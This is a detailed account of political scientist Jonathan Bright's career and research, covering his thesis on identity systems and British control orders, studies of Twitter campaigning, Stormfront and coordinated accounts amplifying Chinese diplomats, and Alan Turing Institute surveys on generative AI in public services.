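# The career of Jonathan Bright, from the Oxford Internet Institute to the Alan Turing Institute

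## Doctoral training and early work on the politics of security

Jonathan Bright is a British political scientist who studies digital technology in politics and government. He completed a doctorate at the European University Institute in Florence in June 2012. He later joined the Oxford Internet Institute, though his staff profile there, *Jonathan Bright*, doesn't give the year. He also became an editor of the journal Policy and Internet. By December 2020 the University of Oxford had made him an Associate Professor, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford academics achieve associate professor status* (2020). In 2022 he moved to the Alan Turing Institute as Head of AI for Public Services, and he later became Head of Online Safety there as well. MIT Technology Review's speaker biography, *Jonathan Bright*, lists both titles. By November 2026 he was affiliated with a company, pattrn.ai,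 according to *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026), a paper he co-wrote.

The Oxford Internet Institute is the University of Oxford's research and teaching department for the social study of the internet. Dutton writes in *Biographical Sketch* that he was its founding director from 2002 to 2011. Helen Margetts, a political scientist who works on digital government, then led it until 2018. Bright specialised there in computational social science, which uses large digital datasets and programmed analysis to study social questions. For example, he and Taha Yasseri tried to estimate election results from traffic to Wikipedia pages, work they discuss in The Policy and Internet Blog's *Can we predict electoral outcomes from Wikipedia traffic?* (2016).

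The Alan Turing Institute is Britain's national centre for research on data science and artificial intelligence. Five universities, including Oxford, and a public research council founded it in 2015, according to the Cambridge Centre for Data-Driven Discovery's *The Alan Turing Institute*. It covered only data science until 2017, when it added artificial intelligence after a government recommendation, according to the University of Manchester's *The Alan Turing Institute*. Bright's work there dealt with generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images on request) and with online harms such as abuse, hate speech and misinformation.

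### The thesis on identity systems

Bright first studied passports and identity cards. His doctoral thesis, *Identification and the politics of information security* (Bright, 2012), which he defended on 1 June 2012, began from a policy that many governments then shared of making identity documents harder to fake. Criminals can use false identities to cross borders, launder money or claim benefits, and distrust of identification was also holding back online commerce and online government. So states spent heavily on electronic identity cards and on biometrics, the automatic matching of a fingerprint, face or iris to a stored record.

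Scholars had already attributed the timing of these systems to crises such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, which make security the overriding concern. They argued that governments can then build systems they could not have built before, and that fear leads people to disregard objections about privacy and liberty. Some writers concluded that European countries were turning into surveillance states.

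Ten years after the attacks, Bright judged this literature "at best incomplete". Many of the systems had run into serious trouble after governments approved them. Some were years late and far over budget. Others were running, but people made little use of features that were meant to be central. It remained hard to build electronic services on top of the systems, and many people doubted that borders were any safer. These problems raised the question of why security politics, if it was as powerful as the literature held, had delivered so little.

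In at least some cases, fear did not prevent critics of biometrics from being heard. The British government cancelled its biometric identity scheme in 2010, after a campaign by civil rights activists and by academics in computer science and law. A similar campaign in Israel failed to stop a similar system, which began operating in 2017, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Controversies in the Data Society 2020*. In *New Surveillance Technologies and Their Publics*, Martin and Donovan (2014) studied a government's attempt to present biometrics as simple and popular, and found that the groups who understood the technology best were often the ones who found it least acceptable.

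This is strong evidence against the older view's claim that Europe had already produced surveillance states. It is weaker evidence against the milder claim that crises widen the powers of government, because even a late and expensive database can widen them. The trouble may also have had causes other than security politics. Public bodies have long struggled to get value from digital projects, and Esnaashari and colleagues attribute this to ageing systems, regulation and organisational inertia, none of which is specific to terrorism. To show that security politics caused the trouble, researchers would need to compare identity systems with large government computer projects that nobody had justified on security grounds.

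Pascal Vennesson supervised the thesis. One of the examiners was Thierry Balzacq of the University of Namur, a leading writer on how governments turn perceived threats into policy. Bright drew on Balzacq's work in an article published the same year. The article concerns a different policy from the thesis, but both examine the neglected period after people have accepted a threat and before anyone knows what the government will do about it.

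### Which rules does a threat break?

The article belongs to a debate about securitisation, the process by which an issue comes to count as a security threat. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, the main figures of what became known as the Copenhagen School, set out the theory in a 1998 book. They argue that no issue is a security threat by nature; someone, often a minister, has to present it as one. The speaker does this by telling a story with a fixed plot, in which our existence is in danger, we are close to a point of no return, and there is a way out. If the audience accepts the story, the speaker can break normal rules to meet the threat, for example by conscripting citizens or limiting their rights.

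In *Securitization, Terror and Control*, Bright (2012) asks which rules are set aside once an audience accepts that something is a security threat. The original theory of securitisation had little to offer here, because its founders required only that the argument resonate enough to make emergency measures possible, not that any measure follow. Mark Salter had already complained that this makes a failed securitisation indistinguishable from a successful one that produces no policy. The theory also did not separate agreeing that there is a threat from agreeing to a particular remedy, although an audience can do the first without the second. After 2001, for example, many Western countries treated terrorism as a security threat but still rejected some of the measures their governments proposed against it.

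Bright first divides the rules into two kinds. Some restrain the speaker who claims there is a security threat, such as a constitutional right that a government would like to set aside, or a convention that parliament should have time to debate a bill. Others are habits of the audience. For example, a campaigner who describes climate change as a security threat usually wants other people to consume less, rather than permission to break the law. The kind of rule determines whose agreement the speaker needs. If a court supervises a restraint, the speaker has to persuade the court. If the rule already contains an exception for security, the speaker may not have to persuade anyone. If the aim is to change habits, the audience must both agree and act.

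That gives the range of rules that might break. To find out how one breaks and the others do not, he follows one British policy from 2001 to about 2010.

### Control orders

After the September 2001 attacks, the British security services suspected some foreign nationals in the country of posing an imminent threat, and the government agreed. It could not easily prosecute them because hard evidence was scarce, the courts did not admit some kinds of surveillance material, and the services did not want to reveal their methods. It could not deport them either, because the European Court of Human Rights had ruled in Chahal against sending people to countries where they might face torture. To act against the suspects, the government would have to set aside the ruling on torture, change how the criminal courts handled secret evidence, or restrict the suspects' rights to liberty and due process.

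A 2001 Act overrode the suspects' rights by allowing the Home Secretary to detain foreign nationals indefinitely without charge if the minister reasonably believed that they endangered national security and suspected that they were terrorists. The government detained 16 men under it between 2001 and 2005. Bright's first conclusion from this case is that once everybody accepts that some rule must be broken, the details of the threat matter less and the argument turns to which rule is strongest.

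In December 2004 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, declared the policy incompatible with human rights law. They did not dispute the emergency and gave ministers a good deal of latitude in judging it, but they objected that detention was out of proportion to the danger and applied only to foreigners. The discrimination was almost incidental, since the policy could have worked without it. The judges therefore left the government's assessment of the threat in place and strengthened the rules limiting its response.

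This left the government little time, because its detention powers would lapse in March 2005 unless Parliament renewed them. It could release the men into the ordinary legal system, defy the judges or find an alternative. Within weeks it announced control orders. A person under an order stayed out of prison but had to follow many conditions, which could include a curfew, daily reports to the police, checks on visitors, a ban on group meetings and limits on internet use. Police surveillance and electronic tags were supposed to enforce them.

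Very little of this was new. More than 50,000 offenders and people on bail had worn tags in the previous year. In 2003 an official review had suggested restrictions short of detention for terrorist suspects, and in 2004 the Home Office had rejected tagging as too weak a protection. Less than a year later, in an emergency, ministers returned to the idea. Bright describes "a certain desperation" in policy areas where a threat has no obvious remedy.

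Tagging also changed what there was to bargain over. When the only choice was between detention and freedom, liberty was a single right that a government either respected or broke. Surveillance let officials deal separately with particular freedoms, such as going out at night, receiving guests or taking a job. Bright calls this disaggregation. It let the government remove many freedoms while maintaining that it had not breached the right to liberty in the European Convention on Human Rights.

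The bill then passed narrowly, despite opposition from inside and outside the governing Labour party, and only after ministers conceded that judges would review individual orders. Charles Clarke, the Home Secretary, told the Commons that a minister was better placed than a judge to assess a suspect, but accepted that a penalty as grave as the loss of liberty called for a judge. In Bright's reading, Clarke was offering a lighter penalty in return for weaker legal protection. Parliament helped to write the measure, whereas the audience in the original theory only accepts or rejects what is proposed.

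The orders kept changing after they became law. In September 2007 the Home Office refused to let one man, known in court as AE, take a school-level course in biology. He wanted to become a doctor. Officials argued that courses in biology and chemistry would give him access to materials and knowledge that he could use for terrorism, though they later allowed him to study English. The Act did not specifically provide for control over a suspect's education. Bright describes such decisions as nested securitisations, because the general alarm about terrorism had created a power that the Home Secretary could then use to treat particular parts of one person's life as security threats.

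Judges, however, quashed particular orders and changed the maximum length of curfews. In June 2009 the Law Lords held that the system breached the right to a fair trial because suspects could not learn the allegations against them. The government revoked two orders rather than disclose the information.

Although the state could stop a man from studying biology, seven of the 45 people it placed under orders absconded. Not everyone wore a tag, and the scheme's independent reviewer said that the government lacked the resources to watch everyone around the clock. Those who stayed had some freedom, but it was hard to use. Cerie Bullivant, whose order a court later quashed, recalled that a liaison officer thought a job would do him good. To take one, he would have needed the Home Office's permission and an employer willing to accept a call from the Home Office about terrorism.

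### The breaking point

Nobody designing a policy from scratch would aim for that combination, which Bright explains as the result of what he calls channelling. Ministers, Parliament and the courts in turn weighed rules against security and against one another, and each decision ruled out some options for the next. Pressure therefore moved towards the rules people regarded as least important or most flexible, which is where Bright locates the breaking point in his subtitle. The protection of physical liberty proved strong, so the pressure fell on the freedom to study, work and see friends.

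This theory may only redescribe what happened, because it could never be wrong if the only way to identify the weakest rule is to wait and see which one breaks. That worry seems fair for the choice made in 2001, since the article offers no separate measure of how strong each rule was beforehand. The choice made in 2005 is better evidence. By then the Law Lords had shown that outright detention would not survive, while leaving the government's view of the threat alone. The Home Office promptly adopted the tagging it had dismissed the year before, although the only obvious change since then was in the standing of one rule. However, the approaching deadline also favoured tagging, and a single case cannot separate the two influences.

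The case is also hard to classify as a "success" or a "failure". Ministers obtained emergency powers, though not the ones they had first wanted, and the powers mostly interfered with rights without abolishing them. Salter had proposed a scale on which an issue enters political debate, becomes a matter of security, gains an accepted solution, and finally brings emergency powers. Bright proposes adding a measure of how far each rule is weakened, from interference to derogation (a formal and limited exemption) to outright suspension.

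Channelling depends on courts and a legislature that can push back, so Bright was cautious about applying his argument to authoritarian states, where rulers rarely face either. He expected channelling to recur in democracies, since surveillance technology was spreading to other areas of security policy and governments were increasingly making that policy through domestic institutions. In January 2011, the coalition government that had taken office the previous year announced a replacement for control orders that kept many of their main features. Bright expected the courts to begin scrutinising the replacement too.

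## Research and journal editing at the Oxford Internet Institute

Bright had joined the Oxford Internet Institute by September 2014, when The Policy and Internet Blog described him as a Research Fellow. He later became a Senior Research Fellow and led a project that tracked divisive and misleading content in British online news, according to his profile at DemTech, Oxford's research programme on democracy and technology. In December 2020, the university made both Bright and Scott Hale, a data scientist who had worked with him on elections, Associate Professors. Bright left in 2022.

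His Oxford Internet Institute profile lists his funding sources over five years. Most were public bodies or charitable foundations, including two British research councils, the European Commission and the Lloyd's Register Foundation. The Department for Work and Pensions and Google also paid for research. In the same period he consulted for Facebook, the Department for International Development and the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection in Britain. He also gave paid lectures on a Foreign Office leadership programme for Indian participants.

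Much of his research used records that people leave behind online. In 2014, he and Tom Nicholls published a study of whether readers influence which political stories editors keep on the front page. They captured the front pages of five British news sites every 15 minutes for six weeks. Articles on a "most read" list were 26% less likely to be removed from the front page than equivalent articles not on the list. Such records rarely show why people acted as they did. An editor might keep a popular story up because readers like it, or because it is important, which may also be why they read it. Bright's work on elections faced the same problem.

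### Did tweeting win votes?

*Does Campaigning on Social Media Make a Difference?* (Bright, Hale and colleagues, 2017) compares the same candidates across Britain's 2015 and 2017 general elections. This comparison is useful because candidates who tweet a lot may also have more money, better staff or more charm, so a link between tweets and votes doesn't show that the tweets won the votes. Earlier studies had each looked at a single election, and their findings conflicted.

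The researchers assembled nearly 6,000 candidacies from seven parties in the 631 constituencies of England, Scotland and Wales, and counted every tweet the candidates sent in the last 24 days before the 2015 and 2017 elections. In 2015, the vote share of candidates with a Twitter account was 8.7 percentage points higher than that of candidates without one, and in 2017 the gap was 13.4 points. Most of this difference came from party, campaign spending and whether the candidate already held the seat. After the researchers allowed for these factors, the gaps shrank to 1.8 and 1.1 points.

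Their strictest test used 818 candidates who stood in both elections and had an account. It assumes that a candidate's vote share depends partly on fixed qualities, such as charisma, and partly on things that vary, such as tweeting. Subtracting the 2015 result from the 2017 result cancels the fixed qualities and leaves:

change in vote share = b × change in log₁₀(tweets) + effects of changes in spending, incumbency and party support

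The researchers estimated b at 0.57. A candidate who sent ten times as many tweets in 2017 as in 2015 therefore typically gained just over half a percentage point, and one who sent twice as many gained about 0.17 points. If 45,000 people vote in a constituency, the tenfold increase amounts to roughly 260 votes. That would rarely change the winner, but 4% of the contests had a margin below one point. Since the thousandth tweet takes about as much effort as the first, Bright and his co-authors advised candidates to send between 100 and 1,000 tweets during a campaign.

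The subtraction removes only factors that stayed the same between the elections. A candidate who worked harder in 2017 probably sent more tweets and also knocked on more doors, so the model's estimate for Twitter would include the effect of the door-knocking. Candidates who stood twice were also unusually successful, as 52% had won in 2015. Bright and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate Twitter from other social media, and that two good campaigns in one constituency might cancel each other out. They thought only a field experiment could fully resolve such problems. Their conclusion that Twitter "does genuinely make a difference" is therefore too strong, though the small association held up under a stricter test than earlier studies had used.

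They also asked how tweets might win votes. Neither having more followers nor replying to people made tweeting more effective. Larger parties seemed to gain more from it than small ones. The researchers inferred that tweets work mainly by attracting journalists and energising activists, rather than by reaching voters directly. This would explain why audience size made no difference, but they had no data on press coverage to test the idea.

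### An echo chamber with opponents in it

Many people worry that the internet sorts users into echo chambers, where they hear only opinions like their own and become more extreme. A common remedy is to expose them to other views. In *Echo Chambers Exist! (But They're Full of Opposing Views)*, Bright, Marchal and colleagues (2020) examined what happens when members of such a group meet opposition. With funding from a European Union research programme, they studied Stormfront, a white nationalist forum whose moderators delete dissent from most of the site but allow it in one section for "opposing views".

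According to the psychologist Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel discomfort when they meet information that contradicts their beliefs, and act to reduce it. If they do this by avoiding the information, hostile posts should attract few replies, committed members should stay away from them, and people who do engage should gradually leave the forum. But a group can also reduce the discomfort by attacking the argument together, in which case hostile posts might attract more replies.

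The researchers collected about 280,000 contributions from seven sections of the forum, covering 2011 to 2013. They then read all 1,468 posts that opened a discussion in the opposing-views section in 2012, and sorted them by whether they supported white nationalism, contradicted it or did neither. Posts that contradicted it drew more than twice as many replies as posts that supported it. People who replied in this section had, on average, contributed more than three times as much to the forum as those who replied elsewhere. Members who commented there were about 17% more likely to post again, with most of the effect in the first 80 minutes.

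From this Bright and colleagues concluded that opposition helps sustain an echo chamber. Their figures support only part of that claim. Hostile posts provoked more argument than friendly ones in the same section. However, friendly posts there attracted equally senior members, and commenting on them raised the chance that a member would return slightly more than commenting on hostile ones did. The section may simply have suited people who enjoyed debate. A safer conclusion is that opposition did not drive members away.

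Members may have looked for reassurance after engaging with a hostile argument, since they made their next contribution outside the section slightly more often than after a friendly one (23% of the time, compared with 20.5%). Inside the section, they repeated stock rebuttals, and moderators sometimes admitted that they let opponents in so that members could practise those rebuttals. Members also took news reports and official statistics out of context to support claims about race. A researcher who measured only the variety of sources on Stormfront could therefore mistake it for an open-minded forum.

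The findings give governments reason to be cautious about countering extremism by showing extremists opposing messages. They do not show that every such message fails, because moderators chose which opponents could stay and had a reason to prefer those who were easy to rebut. The researchers also could not observe people who read without commenting, some of whom may have changed their minds. They could not tell how many contributors on either side meant what they wrote.

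### The Chinese ambassador's supporters

The researchers could not be sure that people on Stormfront were sincere. In two reports from May 2021, Bright and three Oxford colleagues faced the harder problem of determining whether the apparent supporters of Chinese diplomats on Twitter were separate people. The reports followed a seven-month investigation with the Associated Press, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New study finds Chinese actors using social media networks*.

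The wider report, *China's Public Diplomacy Operations*, by Schliebs, Bailey and colleagues, covered 189 diplomatic accounts. Between June 2020 and January 2021, about 150,000 users retweeted these accounts 735,664 times, and the busiest 1% of those users produced nearly half of the retweets. Accounts that Twitter later suspended produced 10% of the total, though Twitter also suspends accounts for reasons unrelated to fake support, such as hate speech.

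In the same report, the researchers criticised how the platforms identified official accounts. Twitter had labelled only 27 of the 189 as belonging to a government. Facebook, one of Bright's consultancy clients, had labelled 66% of the English-language pages of Chinese state media and 22% of those in other foreign languages. After they sent Facebook a list, the figures rose to 96% and 82%.

In the companion report, *China's Inauthentic UK Twitter Diplomacy*, Schliebs, Bailey and colleagues (2021) looked at everyone who had retweeted or replied to Liu Xiaoming, then China's ambassador in London, or his embassy. They identified 62 accounts that appeared to be working together. These made up about 1% of the users who amplified the diplomats but produced 44% of the retweets and 20% of the replies the ambassador received. Many posed as British residents, with names such as GraceUK5.

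Twitter lets people stay anonymous, so a single account rarely reveals whether its owner is a shy supporter or a fake. The researchers looked instead for behaviour that several accounts shared:

- Someone had created 18 of the accounts in five batches, often within minutes of each other.
- Sixteen accounts began amplifying the diplomats on 12 or 13 August 2020, and nine of those were several months or years old.
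- Some accounts retweeted or replied within 60 seconds of each other more than 80 times. They often did this hours or days after the ambassador's original message, so a new post from him could not explain the timing.
- The accounts each used an average of 49 phrases, of four to six words, that the diplomats had also used. Other users averaged 0.5.

The 62 accounts differ from other users partly because the researchers selected them for signs of coordination. Still, chance does not easily explain several different signs in the same small group. Twitter, which had data the researchers could not see, had also suspended 31 of the accounts before they contacted it. Two more had disappeared, and Twitter suspended the other 29 within about a day of being told about them.

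This evidence does not show who ran the network. Schliebs and colleagues did not attribute it to the Chinese state, and they could not tell whether one person or many controlled the accounts. The network may not have influenced many people, because the accounts had few genuine followers and their replies provoked little reaction from real users. The researchers suggested that the retweets might still have made the ambassador look popular, or led Twitter's software to show his messages to more people, but they did not measure either effect.

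### Editing Policy and Internet

While doing this research, Bright helped edit Policy and Internet, a peer-reviewed journal about the internet's implications for public policy. The Policy Studies Organization launched it with the Oxford Internet Institute in 2009. Bright's fellow editors were Helen Margetts, Vili Lehdonvirta and Victoria Nash, according to the Policy Studies Organization's *Policy and Internet*. Wiley publishes the journal for the organisation, according to the University of Rhode Island's *Professors Xu and McLaughlin appointed as editors of leading interdisciplinary journal*.

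In January 2021 the Oxford editors handed the journal to the University of Sydney's Department of Media and Communications. Bright and other past and present editors marked the change with a collection of essays, *The Internet and public policy* (Margetts, Lehdonvirta and colleagues, 2021). Jonathon Hutchinson led the new team until Joanne Gray became editor-in-chief in 2025, according to the journal's announcement (Policy & Internet, 2025).

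Bright used the journal's editorials to examine claims that technology could bring citizens closer to government. In 2015 he and Lehdonvirta wrote about crowdsourcing, in which a government asks a large group of people for ideas or help. They saw promise in it, for example in letting citizens check public spending, but warned of "crowdwashing", where a government uses crowdsourcing partly to look modern. They also cited a citizens' initiative in Finland whose supporters saw their proposal as legitimate, so the government lost legitimacy when it failed to carry the proposal out.

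A year later, Bright and Margetts (2016) took up a related problem in *Big Data and Public Policy*. Governments had built websites where citizens could contribute to policy, but these were often expensive and few people used them. The two editors argued that officials could use big data to learn from information people already produce, such as social media posts. They argued that this would solve low turnout and that even public bodies with little money could afford it, and they recognised that it was also a radically different way of involving citizens.

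The difference matters because people whose posts officials analyse may not know they are taking part, whereas people who fill in a consultation have chosen to tell the government something. A larger group is also not necessarily more representative. Bright had made this point in a 2015 post about cities, noting that not everyone carries a phone or shares their opinions online. The claim about cost was easier to check, and Bright's next large project went to the public bodies that were supposed to benefit.

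### Data science in local government

In the 2015 post, Bright argued that cities could do without expensive sensor networks because phones and cars already produced much of the data they needed. He added that the successes so far were largely anecdotal and that most councils could not afford experiments that might not bring immediate benefits. Google then funded a project on the subject from May 2017 to August 2018. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Data Science in Local Government* gives some of the examples that prompted the project: Lyon planned cycle routes with data from a cycling app, and Cardiff used mobile phone data to help manage traffic.

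Bright, Ganesh and colleagues (2019) published the results in April 2019 in *Data Science for Local Government*. They drew on documents, a national survey of local authorities and interviews with more than 30 practitioners. They defined data science broadly, to include both new techniques and new sources of data. The techniques included machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions. The sources included mobile phone companies and records that a council had collected for another purpose. Even on this definition, they found that British councils still rarely used data science.

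The method probably did not understate the use of data science. An early call for responses, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Survey state of the art of data science in local government*, invited officials across Europe to answer nine questions if they worked with data or relied on it for decisions. People interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply, which would exaggerate its use. The Local Government Association's *Using predictive analytics in local public services* also found that councils' attempts at prediction were generally small and exploratory, and confined to areas such as child protection and housing repairs.

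Money was one of the barriers, contrary to the hope expressed in the 2016 editorial. Data science might help a council save money, but years of cuts had left little to invest in it. OxCAIGG (2021), an Oxford commission on the use of AI in government, quotes researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute on how councils protected frontline staff at the expense of back-office analysts. The researchers found this understandable but had doubts about the cuts. Data that costs nothing to collect still needs someone to clean it, check it for bias and explain it to decision-makers.

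Google's funding is a reason for some caution, because the company would gain if councils bought more of its data and AI services. The main finding, that councils used little data science, did not obviously benefit Google. The recommendations on how to use more data science were closer to its commercial interests, although they also included using it ethically and accountably.

The team extended this research in *Smart Technology and the Emergence of Algorithmic Bureaucracy* (Vogl, Seidelin and colleagues, 2020), an article on how officials and algorithms come to share the work of delivering services. Councils have since become much keener on AI, but some of the old obstacles remain. *Local government data is not AI-ready by default, new report warns* (Horton, 2025) describes research by the Open Data Institute and the technology company Nortal, which found that many councils were running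 AI pilots but most of their datasets were still unfit for use with AI.

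## Leading research on AI for public services

Bright became Head of AI for Public Services at the Alan Turing Institute in 2022. He was working there by October, when a paper he co-wrote listed the institute as his affiliation. The European Commission's and MIT Technology Review's biographies of him give neither the appointment date nor a reason for the move.

His team belonged to the institute's Public Policy Programme, which worked with government on AI. Helen Margetts, his former co-editor, had set up the programme in 2018 with Cosmina Dorobantu, according to UKAuthority's *Promoting data science and AI in public policy*. Margetts directed it until June 2025, according to Pearson's interview with her, *The Risk of Inequity is Always There, Wherever You've Got AI*. The programme's staff had already helped write the government's official guide to using AI ethically and safely. Bright's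 team was a new part of the programme, according to the Alan Turing Institute's job advertisement *Research Associate, AI for Government*. Its task was to study how AI was changing government and what this meant for governments' ability to provide good services to all citizens.

In their October 2022 paper, *Artificial intelligence in government*, Straub, Morgan and colleagues argued that computer scientists and social scientists were studying the same systems in relative isolation, often using overlapping terms such as "comprehensibility", "intelligibility" and "understandability" without distinguishing them. To create a shared vocabulary, the team grouped 69 common terms and proposed three broader concepts for comparing government AI systems. They later estimated how many public servants use AI and where it might save them work.

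### Adoption from the bottom up

Public bodies usually buy technology centrally, with officials defining a problem, choosing a supplier and giving staff the result. ChatGPT was different because anyone with an internet connection could start using it at work. Bright's team called this bottom-up adoption, where a technology spreads through individual workers' choices before their employer decides whether to adopt it. Workers might prefer this because they could fit the tool to their own needs. But if everyone used it differently, public bodies might find it harder to treat people equally.

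In November 2023, Bright, Enock and colleagues surveyed 938 people in the UK who worked in the NHS, schools, universities, social care or the emergency services. *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector* (2024) reports that 22% used generative AI in their work and 45% knew of its use in their area. Use ranged from 11% in social care to 36% in universities. Generative AI had been a consumer product for only about a year, but more respondents used it than used AI that supports decisions, such as a system for prioritising hospital patients (about 10%), or AI that processes images or sound, such as facial recognition (9%).

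Bright and his co-authors later cited two figures for AI use in this survey, 22% and 32%. The first is the share of respondents who used generative AI (209 people, or 22.3%), and the second is the share who used AI of any kind (306 people, or 32.6%). The share who said their workplace had clear guidance on generative AI was also 32%.

The researchers asked only users of generative AI about guidance and trust. Of these users, 61% trusted its outputs, but people who choose a tool are likely to trust it more than people who avoid it. Even among these users, only 53% said they understood who was accountable for what the systems produced. All respondents answered the question about job losses, and 16% worried that AI would eventually replace them, with the highest share in universities, at 25%.

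NHS respondents estimated that they spent almost half their time on bureaucracy and thought AI could reduce this to less than 30%, which would save about one day a week. Bright and colleagues suggested that a saving of this size could make a powerful case for a four-day week. However, nobody had timed the work, and only 17% of the NHS respondents used generative AI. Users expected larger savings than non-users did, which could reflect either their experience with AI or their enthusiasm for it.

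### The survey of March 2025

The team ran a larger survey in March 2025, covering 3,362 public sector workers in the UK, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries. Esnaashari and colleagues published the results in 2026.

In the UK, 55% of respondents had used generative AI at work, compared with 22% in 2023. The comparison overstates the increase, because only the new figure includes people who had stopped using it. Across all four regions, 74% had used some kind of AI and 63% still did, so about 15% of those who had tried it had stopped. If UK users of generative AI stopped at the same rate, about 47% of respondents were still using it, more than double the 2023 figure. The second survey also covered more occupations, including civil servants and technology staff, so the two samples aren't strictly comparable.

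Respondents also said whether their organisation had adopted AI:

| Region | Had used generative AI | Said their organisation had adopted AI |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 55% | 36% |
| United States | 70% | 32% |
| European Union | 65% | 19% |
| South Africa | 84% | Just over 50% |

Individual use was higher than formal adoption in every region, as one would expect if workers were adopting AI before their organisations did. The gap was especially wide in EU education, where 86% of respondents used some form of AI but only 22% said their organisation had adopted it.

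The two kinds of adoption are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. Some workers may not know what their employer has approved. Microsoft Copilot, one of the most popular tools after ChatGPT, can also come with office software that the employer has bought. In his slides *Regulating the future* (Bright, 2023), Bright gave Copilot as an example of AI that reaches busy professionals directly, and noted that its effect on their sense of professional responsibility was unclear.

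Both surveys recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than their colleagues. Comparisons between countries are particularly weak, because the researchers did not weight the 2025 results to match each country's workforce and offered the questionnaire only in English. In South Africa, for example, 52% of respondents were under 30, compared with 12% in the UK, and younger people used AI more in every country. Only 59 respondents were from France. The comparison between individual use and formal adoption is more reliable, because the same people answered both questions.

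The definitions of decision-support and perceptive AI printed in the paper refer only to healthcare, although just 20% of respondents worked in it. The definition of perceptive AI describes predicting missed appointments rather than recognising images or sounds. If respondents saw these definitions, the figures for those two types are hard to interpret.

More than half of respondents said there wasn't enough guidance on using AI. The British government had published a framework for generative AI in January 2024, but only 8% of UK respondents said they had heard of it. So did 9% of American respondents, who had little reason to know a document written for British civil servants. Some people probably claimed to recognise titles they had never seen, so true awareness in the UK may have been below 8%.

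### Scoring 143 million transactions

Between the two surveys, the team estimated how much government work AI could take over. In *AI for bureaucratic productivity*, Straub, Hashem and colleagues (2024) identified 377 online services run by central government, which handle about 965 million transactions a year. More than 600 million of these are checks on whether a vehicle is taxed. The researchers therefore concentrated on 201 services that require a decision and an exchange of information, such as issuing an urgent passport. These account for 143 million transactions a year.

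To score a service, a researcher read its web page, followed the application process and inferred what officials would need to do. The researcher then matched this work to an international list of 193 tasks, such as verifying information or filing documents. Following earlier work in labour economics, the team classed each task as routine, meaning repetitive and rule-based, or non-routine. The score is the share that is routine:

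automatability = routine tasks ÷ all tasks

A service with six routine tasks and two non-routine ones scores 0.75, the threshold for "highly automatable". Of the 201 services, 149 reached it, including all of the two driving agencies' services. Appeals against immigration decisions scored among the lowest. The services above the threshold handled 84% of the 143 million transactions.

The researchers then asked what would happen if AI saved an average of one minute on each of those transactions:

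- 84% of 143 million is about 120 million transactions, so the saving is 120 million minutes, or 2 million hours.
- A full-time employee works 36.4 hours a week for 46.5 weeks, or about 1,693 hours a year.
- Dividing 2 million by 1,693 gives about 1,180 person-years, which they rounded to 1,200.

The paper's summary attributes the 1,200 years to saving a minute on every complex transaction, but saving a minute on all 143 million would come to about 1,400 years.

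The researchers called this a "huge potential opportunity", but it is small relative to the civil service. By their figures, about 280,000 civil servants work in service delivery, and 1,200 person-years is roughly 0.4% of their annual work. One minute is only an illustration, though, and saving ten minutes would release 12,000 person-years, or more than 4%. The team had no data on how long the transactions take, so the study can't show which figure is more realistic.

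The lack of timings also affects the scores, because every task counts equally. A service with six quick filing tasks and one long interview would score 0.86 and count as highly automatable, even if the interview took up most of the official's day. The average service had only about seven tasks, so reclassifying one task could move a service across the threshold.

It is also unclear how much of this potential is specific to AI. The scoring method builds on a 2003 study by David Autor and colleagues, who argued that computers could take over routine tasks because programmers could write explicit rules for them. A high score therefore supports using ordinary software as much as it supports using AI. Straub and colleagues also did not measure how much of the work computers were already doing, so some of it may already be automated. For example, one of the most common tasks on their list was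 storing completed documents on a computer.

Other features of the study may make the estimate too low. Generative AI can help with some non-routine work, and when the team examined 20 low-scoring services, they judged that 14 had medium potential for using generative AI and one had high potential. They also left out the NHS, local government and the work of maintaining existing claims. They counted 444,000 new claims a year for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, but not the almost 1.4 million existing ones.

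The number of transactions is uncertain. The team found recorded volumes for only 118 of the 377 services, and estimated the other 259 mainly from visits to their web pages. They pointed out that these estimates made up only 99 million of the 965 million transactions. But most of the 965 million are vehicle tax checks, and the estimates account for more than a quarter of the rest, so errors could matter more for the 143 million than for the headline figure.

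### From potential to savings

AI can produce savings in public services only if they adopt it. British public service productivity grew by only 0.2% a year between 1997 and 2019, despite two decades of digital programmes. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee has identified old technology, poor data and a shortage of digital skills as risks to AI adoption, according to the University of Sheffield's *CMI Experts Influence Public Accounts Committee Report on AI in Government*.

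In the 2025 survey, 79% of AI users said it had improved their productivity, and 67% of those who used generative AI said it freed time for more creative or enjoyable work. But most used it to write emails and edit documents, and they used it least for work directly with the public. Automating passport or licence applications is different because an employer has to redesign the service, and only 36% of UK respondents said their employer had adopted any AI. The survey therefore supports the objection that most of the potential in the transactions study remained unrealised, though it doesn't show that the potential never existed.

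In a 2024 Futurescot interview, *Public acceptance paves way for the digital revolution*, Bright feared that government would save time with AI but then "squander a lot of the savings by increasing requirements". For example, if AI made it quick to write a 1,000-word report, a manager might ask for 5,000 words.

By March 2025, fewer than 20% of generative AI users in the UK said that the technology had increased what was expected of them. The share was also below 20% in the EU and the United States, but above half in South Africa, and 29% across the four regions. In their summary, Esnaashari and colleagues treat the 29% as low and as a reason to doubt that the technology has transformed work, presumably because managers who saw large gains would ask for more. But in their discussion, they worry that it is high enough that new demands may be absorbing the time saved.

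The first interpretation fits Britain better. Most users felt more productive, but few of their managers seemed to have demanded more of them. Workers might have been using the time to do their jobs better, or they might have overestimated how much they were saving. To find out which, employers would have to measure output and workload before and after staff began using AI, because a survey of opinions can't distinguish between the two.

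In *Mapping the Potential*, Hashem, Bright and colleagues (2025) used records of how public sector workers spend their days. They estimated that generative AI could support about 41% of working time, according to Werner's *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work* (2025). The records gave them better data on time than the transactions study had, but the 41% figure is again an estimate of potential.

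### Optimism and its conditions

After Labour won the 2024 general election, Bright turned these findings into advice for the new government. In *How to Build Progressive Public Services with Data Science and Artificial Intelligence*, published in The Political Quarterly, Margetts, Dorobantu and Bright (2024) argued that technology could improve services without major increases in spending. They wrote that AI could speed up the 120 million highly automatable transactions, and that data science could help ministers allocate a budget of £1.2 trillion.

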